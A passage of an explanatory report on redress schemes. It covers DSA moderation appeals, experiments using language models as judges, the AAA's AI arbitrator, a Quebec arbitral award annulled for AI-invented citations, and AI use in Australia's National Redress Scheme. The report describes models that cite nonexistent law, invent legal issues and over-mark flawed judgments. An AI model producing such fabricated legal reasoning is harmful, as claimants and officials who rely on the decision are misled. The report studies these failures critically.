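Platform B looks better because its reversal rate is lower, but it makes twice as many mistakes and leaves far more of them uncorrected. A regulator that punished high reversal rates would give platforms a reason to make appealing harder or to reject good appeals.

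A platform can reverse a large share of the decisions users appeal but only a small share of all its removals. TikTok reports that it reversed 46.2% of the EU decisions that users appealed, while the 8.4 million videos it reinstated worldwide in late 2025 were only 4.8% of those it removed. These figures cover different places, periods and kinds of decision, and the 4.8% is not an error rate because it leaves out wrong removals that nobody noticed.

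Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reversals do not correct an error in the original decision. A shop might take down a product because the seller's safety certificate is missing and restore it when the certificate arrives. This could explain some of the very high reversal rates at SHEIN and Google Shopping.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. But the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the law also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The best check would be for outsiders to review a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. If 5% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 2,000 removals would be enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point.

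### Who does not appeal

Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that most people in the EU had no idea the out-of-court dispute bodies existed when they opened in 2024. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which also complains that platforms still do not tell users about the bodies clearly enough.

Publicity and organised groups seem to affect how many disputes people file at least as much as the number of bad decisions does. Users in Belgium sent Appeals Centre Europe more eligible disputes than users in Germany, which has about seven times as many people. One of the three campaign groups is Belgian, and some Germans probably went to User Rights instead. Language must also put people off. The disputed post can be in most EU languages, but users have to fill in the form in one of seven, which do not include Czech, Greek or Romanian.

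Some users may not complain because they could be suspended for it. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints, and platforms did so 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, with YouTube responsible for 1.52 million of these suspensions. The rule may deal with abuse, but someone who has already lost one appeal might not risk another. If a platform wrongly rejected a user's earlier complaints, a suspension would punish that user for making valid complaints.

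Platforms could learn more about the appeals that users never file by contacting a random sample of users whose posts they had removed and offering to review the decision without a form. If those reviews found many errors among users who had not appealed, the platform would know that its appeals process was missing those errors.

### Whether a few cases can correct a rule

Meta's Oversight Board handles mass appeals by deciding only dozens of cases a year, chosen because they raise wider questions. Meta created and funds the board, whose members are outside experts. The board's decision on a particular post binds Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta has also committed to applying a decision to identical posts in the same context where technically feasible. One case can therefore affect many users, though people whose posts differ slightly may get nothing.

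Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers the Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes. It decides thousands of disputes but its decisions make no general findings about policy, so other people have to look for the patterns. When the Slovak group digiQ sent it disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up, it overturned 84% of the platforms' decisions in cases where it could see the content. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had escaped automated filters or had never been assessed.

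The 84% figure doesn't measure how often a platform misjudges Slovak posts, because the campaign group digiQ chose which ones to submit, but it does give engineers a good idea of where to look. They could test the filter on a random sample of Slovak posts and retrain it if it performs badly. They could then run the new version over older posts to correct mistakes that affected people who never complained.

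Some appeals succeed because a platform misapplied a sound rule. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. Meta restored the photograph in March 2026 after Appeals Centre Europe found for the photographer. If software had failed to recognise the blurring, Meta could look for other photographs wrongly removed for the same reason, whereas a single moderator's mistake might have affected no others.

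Regulators can turn individual complaints into a change for everyone, but slowly. The Irish regulator passed dozens of user complaints to the European Commission, which had opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to improve reporting and internal appeals legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes, so they will arrive almost three years after the case began.

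Easier reporting will help only if platforms make better decisions. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even though it pursued internal complaints and often out-of-court proceedings. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, adds that Meta's commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. Regulators could require platforms to keep the content behind every suspension and to restore the account if they cannot produce it, so that platforms would not gain anything by losing the evidence. Some people who deserved their ban would get back in, so the rule would need an exception for serious dangers such as child abuse.

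## Experiments with AI models as judges

Most online dispute systems automate the steps around a decision, such as collecting statements and setting deadlines. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can make the decision itself. They mostly use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write a reasoned judgment from a case file. The most informative experiments give a model a case that human judges have already decided under similar conditions.

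### A war crimes appeal in four versions

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on the real trial of a Yugoslav general. The general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether such help is a crime only if the helper specifically directed it at the attacks. Spamann and Klöhn varied two details, creating four versions of the case. Judges read an earlier ruling that supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant either regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character was not supposed to affect the legal question.

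In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version of the case 25 times to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model. They compared its decisions with the judges' decisions and with those of law students from a later experiment. The approximate rates below follow from the differences they report.

| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
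| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o and the students treated both men about equally. GPT-4o responded to precedent, but it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when precedent favoured reversing them. This was not necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding the lower court, as appeal courts usually do. In a redress scheme, the same tendency would favour the agency whose decision the claimant is challenging.

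The comparison has other limits. The judges had only an hour, and three of them wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 judges. GPT-4o could not take in the full trial judgment, so it worked from summaries that may have left out signs of the defendant's character. When newer models read the complete file, the defendant's character affected the results in four of eight tests, and in one of those the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

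### Whether following the law is a virtue in redress

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they stick closely to legal rules. Posner and Saran doubt that formalism made GPT-4o the better judge. Their reason is that it decided cases as the students did, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. But students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's manners.

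Whether a formalist judge would help victims depends on what went wrong. A formalist would have helped Robodebt's victims, because income averaging was unlawful. But the Dutch childcare benefit law was itself harsh, and a judge who applied it faithfully would have rejected many of the parents' appeals.

A redress scheme can correct for a harsh law by writing generous rules, for example by telling assessors to believe a claimant unless they can disprove the account. A formalist model would apply the generous rule to rude claimants as well as likeable ones, which is an advantage because people who have fought an agency for ten years are sometimes rude.

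Some facts that arouse sympathy are also evidence. A postmaster's depression should increase the award if Horizon caused it, but it should not make an assessor more likely to believe an unrelated claim about lost stock. The war crimes experiment could not show whether a model can make this distinction, because the defendant's character was meant to be irrelevant.

Instructions can change a model's behaviour in ways its operator did not intend. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped responding to precedent. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its assessment. A scheme would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever someone rewrote the instructions, even if the change looked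 harmless.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, that compared three AI models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly, while people balanced the two. Whoever writes the instructions for models like these therefore has far more influence over the outcome than someone who writes guidance for human caseworkers.

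The choice of model can matter just as much. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five AI systems whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party rather than deciding a case, and both answers are defensible. But an agency that chose an AI supplier on price could unknowingly adopt a legal policy along with the model.

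### Newer models and a cap on damages

GPT-4o's results are now out of date. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a case much closer to redress, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman suffers $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law at the time capped damages for such harm at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

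Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case by varying where the court sits, where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived.

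GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The human judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time, though sympathy did not appear to influence them. They seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%.

Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been legitimate. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's test leaves room for other answers, and a judge might reasonably use that room to compensate a badly injured woman in full. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often judges get the law wrong in real cases. GPT-5's perfect score is more informative, although it comes from eight versions of one legal question.

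The older GPT-4.1 scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but its mistakes followed a pattern. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. Running it again would have produced the same wrong answers. Robodebt failed in the same way. Testers who check each type of case separately can quickly find such a fault, which is easy to miss in the average score.

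OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, but nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with the latest ones, or any such experiment on benefit appeals. The newest models are probably at least as good as GPT-5 at legal tasks, since *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that scores on LegalBench, a large collection of such tasks, largely track a model's general ability.

### Putting a figure on a loss

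In the car accident case, the court had already valued the woman's injuries, so GPT-5 only had to choose between two totals. Many redress claims depend on the valuation itself. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial harm, such as distress. Showing them similar cases or asking them to reason step by step did not make them reliably better than simply guessing the median award from earlier cases.

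Some of the largest errors came in cases with many applicants. The court awarded €12,500 in a case with 90 applicants, but a model predicted €450,000, or €5,000 per applicant. In a case with 195 applicants, the court awarded €7,500, but the model predicted €1.5 million. The models' explanations often sounded plausible even when the amounts were far off.

The Horizon inquiry wanted claimants to receive what a civil court would give them. A model that misjudges court awards this badly could not apply that standard, although multiplying an award by the number of victims is not obviously less just than awarding 90 people about €139 each. A tariff would make the task easier, because the model would only have to choose the category of injury.

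*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gives more encouraging results for criminal sentencing. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence that the models are consistent, but weak evidence that they are accurate. The paper argues that being closer to the average puts the models closer to any plausible right answer, but that does not follow. If three judges choose four, six and eight years, and a model always chooses six, the model matches their average exactly. But if the right sentence is nine years, the judge who chose eight is closest.

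### The Polish exam for appeal judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on a fictional case. To pass the written part, they must score at least 50 points out of 100 and make no fundamental errors.

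Unlike human candidates, the models had access to legislation and past rulings. All three failed the written part. Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to mark the same three judgments, giving it the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

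The examiners gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions, but GPT-4o gave every model 28 points. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional enough to impress even the examiners at first. Such drafts are a serious danger if a busy official has to approve them, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

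The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. But greater strictness could hardly explain a gap of 77 points over Bielik's judgment, which they said resembled a draft outline.

Karp and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on one exam, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that language models "remain fundamentally incapable of replacing a human judge". GPT-4.1, the best of the three, was among the worst in the car accident experiment, where GPT-5 made no mistakes. But choosing between two states' laws is a narrower task than writing a whole judgment, so GPT-5's success does not show that it would pass the Polish exam. Someone should repeat the exam with current models and examiners who do not know which candidates are human.

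### Agreement beyond chance

The same models did much better on formal checks, such as whether an appeal arrived on time. Across 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. But only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that marked every appeal as on time would be right 96% of the time on that question without catching any of the late ones.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is a measure of agreement that corrects for this problem:

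κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two decision-makers would agree by chance if each approved and refused cases at their usual rates but ignored the facts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose an expert and an AI system each decide the same 100 claims:

| | AI approves | AI refuses | Total |
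|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approves | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Expert refuses | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 claims, which sounds good. But each approves 90% of claims, so luck alone would make them agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1):

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

The kappa is low because they hardly ever refuse the same people. If each had approved half the claims, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

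Kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so a scheme should publish the full table as well. If the expert in this example is right, the AI system has wrongly refused seven people, and the kappa score alone would not show that.

### Models that are consistent and biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest test of models as evaluators, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Nearly all the tasks involved choosing the better of two answers to a general question, for example in mathematics, coding or creative writing. None involved legal claims, but a model that compares a claimant's account with an agency's could have the same weaknesses as the models tested.

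Norman and colleagues measured position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased model should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose one position about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points too often. Yet it was also the most consistent model when it repeated the same comparisons, scoring 0.992 out of 1, so a test of consistency alone would not have revealed its bias.

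Larger models usually did better. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by only 0.4 points. A scheme could protect claimants by running each comparison in both orders and sending the case to a person if the answers differ.

Current models do much better than older ones on hard questions with objectively right answers. GPT-4o chose the right answer 67% of the time (kappa 0.31), compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 (kappa 0.88). Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering, so those models might do even better in ordinary use.

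On a different set of questions, where human preferences decided the right answer, the best model agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which seems at most partly right. They say the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, or tie) were about equally common, which would put chance agreement at about 33% and the kappa at about 0.77. The 85% figure leaves out ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The result is still a useful warning against relying on raw agreement, but it does not show that models are nearly as poor as the kappas suggest.

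Other general tests have found contradictions within a single model's decisions. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to score answers from one to five and also to compare them in pairs. For one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the scores and the comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs. If that happened in compensation decisions, a claimant could get a smaller award than someone whose case the same system judged weaker. Finer scores and a better way of combining the model's answers reduced the conflicts to 15% of pairs.

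Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, found that reformatting or rephrasing an answer could change the score an AI judge gave it. They limit the effect by shrinking the differences between scores and adding random noise. This may work for ranking chatbots, but few claimants would accept a random change to their award. The method also covers only biases that somebody has thought to measure.

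Skilled advocacy is a more serious source of bias in redress, because legal help is so unequal. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge must be open to persuasion without simply favouring the better advocate. They took 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, used AI models to write stronger and weaker arguments for each side, and measured how the arguments changed other models' decisions. Earlier research they review suggests that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

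A redress scheme could adapt this method by having a lawyer rewrite a set of real claims without adding any facts. If the system awarded noticeably more money for the rewritten claims than for the originals, it would be rewarding people who can afford a lawyer. Human assessors may well have the same bias, and the scheme could test them the same way.

### How people judge the fairness of an AI decision

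A claimant may reject an accurate decision if the procedure seems unfair. Psychologists have long known that people value being heard, even when it cannot change the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set people a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to affect the target thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

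In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings decided by either a human or an AI system. The proceedings also varied in whether the person affected got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to understand. Participants generally rated the human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave understandable decisions. They rated an AI judge that did both about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

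The preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and careful consideration than from a feeling that a machine cannot listen. People might therefore trust AI judges more as evidence of their accuracy grows. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) points to a possible exception in emotionally complex cases. People trusted human judges more in general, but their trust in algorithms was especially low for these cases. Many of the claims that remain after automatic refunds are of this kind, such as those about lost homes or broken families.

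People may object less if AI only assists a human judge. In a nationally representative survey in Kenya, respondents considered it no less legitimate for a judge to rely on a computer's legal research than on a human assistant's. The result may not extend to systems with a larger role, such as recommending the outcome for a judge to approve.

The participants in these studies judged imagined cases, mostly other people's. Real claimants may differ: one postmaster bankrupted by faulty software might refuse to let another program decide the claim, while another might prefer a program to the Post Office's own staff. Scheme administrators will have to ask their own claimants how they view AI decisions, including those who lost, because people tend to think better of a procedure that gave them money.

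Hearings and reasons can also make a bad procedure look fair. An AI system could invite claimants to tell their story and then reach the decision it would have reached anyway. Katz and Zamir found that requiring models to give reasons had little effect on their decisions. Human judges' reasons can also mislead. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced them. A scheme could test whether hearings affect decisions by removing what the claimant said from a sample of files and checking how often the decision changes.

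### Accuracy, consistency, freedom from bias and acceptance

A good result on one of these properties is weak evidence about the other three, so a scheme has to test each one separately.

| Property | A practical test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare decisions with those of several experts who have time to study the claim, including refusals that nobody appealed |
| Consistency | Submit the same claim twice, some weeks apart |
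| Freedom from bias | Change a detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's name or the order of the documents |
| Acceptance | Ask claimants whether the procedure was fair, and report winners and losers separately |

High accuracy can hide severe bias if the mistakes fall on a small group. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. If all 50 mistakes concern the 100 people who wrote in a minority language, the system is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for them.

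Human decision-makers need the same tests, because an AI's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of the people it would help or replace. An AI that wrongly refuses 8% of valid claims would be better than caseworkers who wrongly refuse 15%, but worse than caseworkers who wrongly refuse 4%. Few administrators know their caseworkers' rate. Michigan's unemployment agency learned how often its staff had been wrong about fraud only after a lawsuit.

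Human judges' decisions can also be mechanical, which is easy to miss when AI is compared with an ideal judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few facts can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A study of Israeli parole hearings reported that judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which could explain much of the pattern. Hearing the cases in random order would have shown whether timing affected the decisions.

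A redress scheme could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. It could take 200 claims already reviewed by experts, remove the claimants' identifying details, and mix the claims in random order into the ordinary work of both caseworkers and software. If the software got 90% right, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The experts should also read the reasons for any decision they disagree with, because a caseworker who departed from a rule may have noticed an injustice that the people who wrote the rule missed.

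## AI in working arbitration and redress schemes

A few organisations already use AI on real disputes and claims, mostly to prepare material for a person who makes the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit that administers arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" that goes further by drafting the entire award, which is the arbitrator's binding decision.

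### How the AI arbitrator works

The system handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The AAA built it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes what happens next:

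1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary of its own case.
3. The AI writes a timeline and a summary of the whole dispute. Both sides can comment on these for the arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

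In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". Having the parties check how the AI has understood their case is a good feature, because they know the case best and can see whether it has missed something. A redress scheme could do the same by showing claimants its understanding of their claim before deciding it. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can correct a misread invoice but not bad reasoning by the AI. They also cannot tell how much of the final reasoning is the arbitrator's own.

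The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict how an arbitrator might decide a case before it is filed. A lawyer might use it to learn which arguments succeed with the system and rewrite a submission accordingly. In a construction dispute, both firms can probably afford to do this. In a redress scheme, an agency's legal department could test hundreds of cases, but most claimants would not test their own.

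### Projected savings and missing case counts

The American Arbitration Association's website advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that arrive 20–25% sooner. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives the same figures but attributes them to "early testing" against ordinary documents-only arbitration. They probably come mainly from trials before the launch, since a system that opened in November could not have finished many cases by the end of the year. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* treats them as expected savings that real cases still have to confirm.

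Akin reports that the AAA projects a larger reduction, with a typical small case taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the reduction in the tests. A cut of 20–25% would shorten the time only to 45 to 60 days.

The AAA does not appear to have published how many cases the AI arbitrator has handled, or how often human arbitrators changed its drafts. If they changed the result in only 2% of cases, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be approving them without checking them properly. To find out, the AAA could ask a second arbitrator to decide some of the same cases without seeing the draft. It could then compare how often the two decisions differ with how often two arbitrators disagree when neither has used AI.

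In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece from May 2026, a supporter of the project responds to the worry about rubber-stamping. The supporter prefers "not to be cynical" and expects arbitrators to be especially careful because they are taking part in an important experiment. Arbitrators may be that careful in the first few dozen cases, but this is little reassurance about the thousandth. The piece also admits that nobody yet knows whether AI can decide any type of arbitration case, and argues that trying is the only way to find out.

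So far the AAA has tried this on a small part of its work. Of the more than 580,000 new cases it received in 2025, over 511,000 were insurance claims under New York's no-fault system. These claims look much more like mass redress than construction disputes do, but the AI that the annual report describes for them only sorts and labels incoming documents.

### The annulled award in Quebec

In a Canadian case, an arbitrator relied on AI without the parties' agreement. The Osman Health Centre, which provided accommodation for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from Santé Québec, the public health authority. The contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but Osman gave notice almost three years after the authority refused. In August 2025 the arbitrator upheld the deadline and dismissed the claim.

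The arbitrator's analysis cited six authorities. Five did not exist: three court cases, an academic article and an earlier arbitral award. The sixth was a real labour tribunal decision, but it did not support the arbitrator's point, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

Osman and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and the court did so in April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. It was apparently the first state court anywhere to set aside an award drafted by AI, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, an article on the arbitration blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons. Because every authority cited in the award was invented or irrelevant, the court concluded that the arbitrator had handed the reasoning over to AI.

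The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI, but they may not let someone or something else take over the reasoning and the writing. They can still rely on researchers, clerical staff and translators, and try out ideas on colleagues. Even an award with an invented citation can survive if the fault could not reasonably have affected the outcome.

Osman may not gain much from winning. The court also considered the 90-day rule valid, so the arbitrator had apparently reached a defensible result for invented reasons. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could well dismiss the claim again. Redress schemes should take this seriously, because a decision with the right outcome may still fail if nobody with the authority to decide worked out the reasons. Redoing one award takes two parties some time and money, but a scheme that had used the same method on 10,000 claims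 might have to decide them all again.

The ruling does not apply straightforwardly to public redress, where claimants do not choose who assesses their claims. It also does not settle whether the AAA's procedure is lawful. Parties to an AAA case have agreed to an AI draft, which addresses much of the Quebec court's objection, but a system that analyses the issues and writes the award does more than a translator or a researcher.

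Osman could prove its case because anyone can look up a citation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how a party could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such glaring mistakes. If a model cited six real cases but misinterpreted all of them, the evidence of excessive reliance would be much weaker. The losing side would need to know how the arbitrator had used AI, for example from a record of the draft and the changes to it.

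### The queue at Australia's National Redress Scheme

The National Redress Scheme is a mass scheme with a severe backlog. It opened in July 2018 for people who were sexually abused as children in Australian institutions such as churches, orphanages and sports clubs. It offers up to A$150,000, counselling, and a personal response from the institution. Survivors do not have to prove their case to a court's standard, and should receive an offer if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that they are eligible.

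The Australian National Audit Office reported that the scheme had received 63,738 applications by 30 June 2025, took 16.3 months on average to process one, and had completed 33%. The audit's figures from four days later show that the scheme had told 36% of applicants their outcome and paid 30%. Adding people who had withdrawn to those with an outcome gives 40%. The 33% matches none of these figures, and may count claims as complete only after the applicant has replied to an offer.

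The scheme's own figures for the end of June 2026, in a monthly update by the National Redress Scheme (2026), show what happened over the following year:

| | 4 July 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 63,995 | 82,381 | +18,386 |
| Applicants told their outcome | 22,721 | 29,478 | +6,757 |
| Withdrawn or closed | 2,979 | 5,541 | +2,562 |
| Waiting for an outcome | 38,295 | 47,362 | +9,067 |

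The ministers who oversee the scheme announced that it had processed 9,358 applications that year, beating its target of 8,400 (Department of Social Services' *Scheme update*). That figure is close to the total of outcomes, withdrawals and closures, 9,319, so about a quarter of the "processed" applications seem to have ended without a decision on redress. Some of these may be older cases, because the scheme only recently began including closed applications in its figures. The ministers also said that "more than 27,000" people had received an outcome, which is true but about 2,000 below the scheme's own count.

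The 16.3-month average covers only finished applications, so it is a poor guide for someone applying now. At the 2025–26 pace, the scheme would need another five years to get through everyone waiting in June 2026. The queue had grown to 48,210 by the end of July, according to the National Redress Scheme's next update (2026).

Applications close on 30 June 2027, and the law ends the scheme a year later. If people keep applying at the recent rate of 1,687 a month, staff will have to finish about 2,900 applications a month to clear the queue before the scheme ends, compared with the 966 they resolved in July. Ministers have promised to process every application, but according to legal advice reported by the auditors, the rules could extend the work by only one year. Even with that extra year, staff would have to work about twice as fast as in July.

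### What the redress scheme uses AI for

In June 2026 Michael Lye, head of the Department of Social Services, told a Senate committee that AI was helping to make "faster decisions". It could confirm when a person was at an institution and whether a known offender was there at the same time. Staff reviewed all decisions the AI made, according to Garbutt-Young's *Officials turn to AI to speed up sexual assault claims*.

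The Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, updated in October 2026, describes a much more limited tool, which turns scanned and handwritten applications into searchable text. Staff check the text against the original before acting on it, and the tool "does not make decisions or determine outcomes". Perhaps Lye was describing what staff could do with the searchable text, or a plan that the department later narrowed. Survivors cannot tell from the two accounts whether software compares their story with an institution's records.

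An earlier version of the statement adds to the uncertainty. In January 2026 it did not mention the redress scheme, and its list of excluded uses of AI included "decision making and administrative action", according to a copy in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Social Services*, a university project that tracks such statements. By October the department had removed that phrase from the list. The department still says that none of its AI uses would "significantly affect individuals".

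The department's case for the tool is reasonable. Typing out thousands of handwritten forms takes time that staff could spend on survivors, and checking dates against records might spare people from answering the same painful question again. But a true claim can fail a check, because a children's home may have lost its registers or the survivor may be the first person to report a particular offender. The danger is that staff could then hold the mismatch against the survivor, as happened under Robodebt. The department has not said publicly whether they do this or look further, as the UN Compensation Commission did.

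Mistakes in reading handwriting would also fall unevenly. Parliament of Australia's *Redress experiences*, a chapter of a committee report, gives the number of online and paper applications up to August 2024:

| Applicants | Online | Paper | Share on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,332 | 20,948 | 45% |
| First Nations | 7,112 | 8,921 | 56% |
| People with a disability | 5,761 | 10,499 | 65% |
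| Prisoners | 46 | 2,692 | 98% |

If the software read 1971 as 1977, an institution could search the wrong years and report that it had no record of the child. Staff are supposed to catch such errors, but a wrong digit on a long form is easy to miss. The department publishes no error rate for the tool. A useful one would count wrong names, dates and places, because one wrong digit can affect a claim more than many misspelt words.

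The tool can shorten only part of the wait. Of the 31,803 applications that staff could work on in July 2026, about half were at the stage of gathering information, which includes asking institutions for their records. Another 6,898 were with a decision-maker. Better software will not make institutions such as churches reply, although it might help staff send them the right question sooner.

The scheme sped up in 2026, finishing more than 1,000 applications in each of March and May. Ministers credited simpler procedures, better sorting of applications, work on the backlog and more decision-makers, but did not mention AI. The department has published no evaluation that separates AI's effect from the effects of these other changes.

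The department also has little idea how often its staff make mistakes without AI. In 2021 it planned to check samples of its decision-makers' work for consistency, but the Australian National Audit Office found that it never did. In the six months to July 2026 the scheme completed 179 reviews requested by applicants, and 38.5% led to a higher payment, but these reviews don't show the overall error rate because most applicants never ask for one.

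Survivors' opinions of the AI are almost entirely missing from the public debate. Garbutt-Young's report quotes officials but no survivors. A year earlier, Knowmore, a legal service for survivors, had raised both delays and breaches of confidentiality in its submission, *the Department of Social Services' management of the National Redress Scheme* (2025). Survivors who have waited two years might welcome any help, but those whose privacy the scheme has breached might not want software to read accounts of their abuse. An independent review of the scheme collected feedback in July 2026, a month after Lye's announcement, so both groups may have responded.

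### AI summaries of asylum interviews

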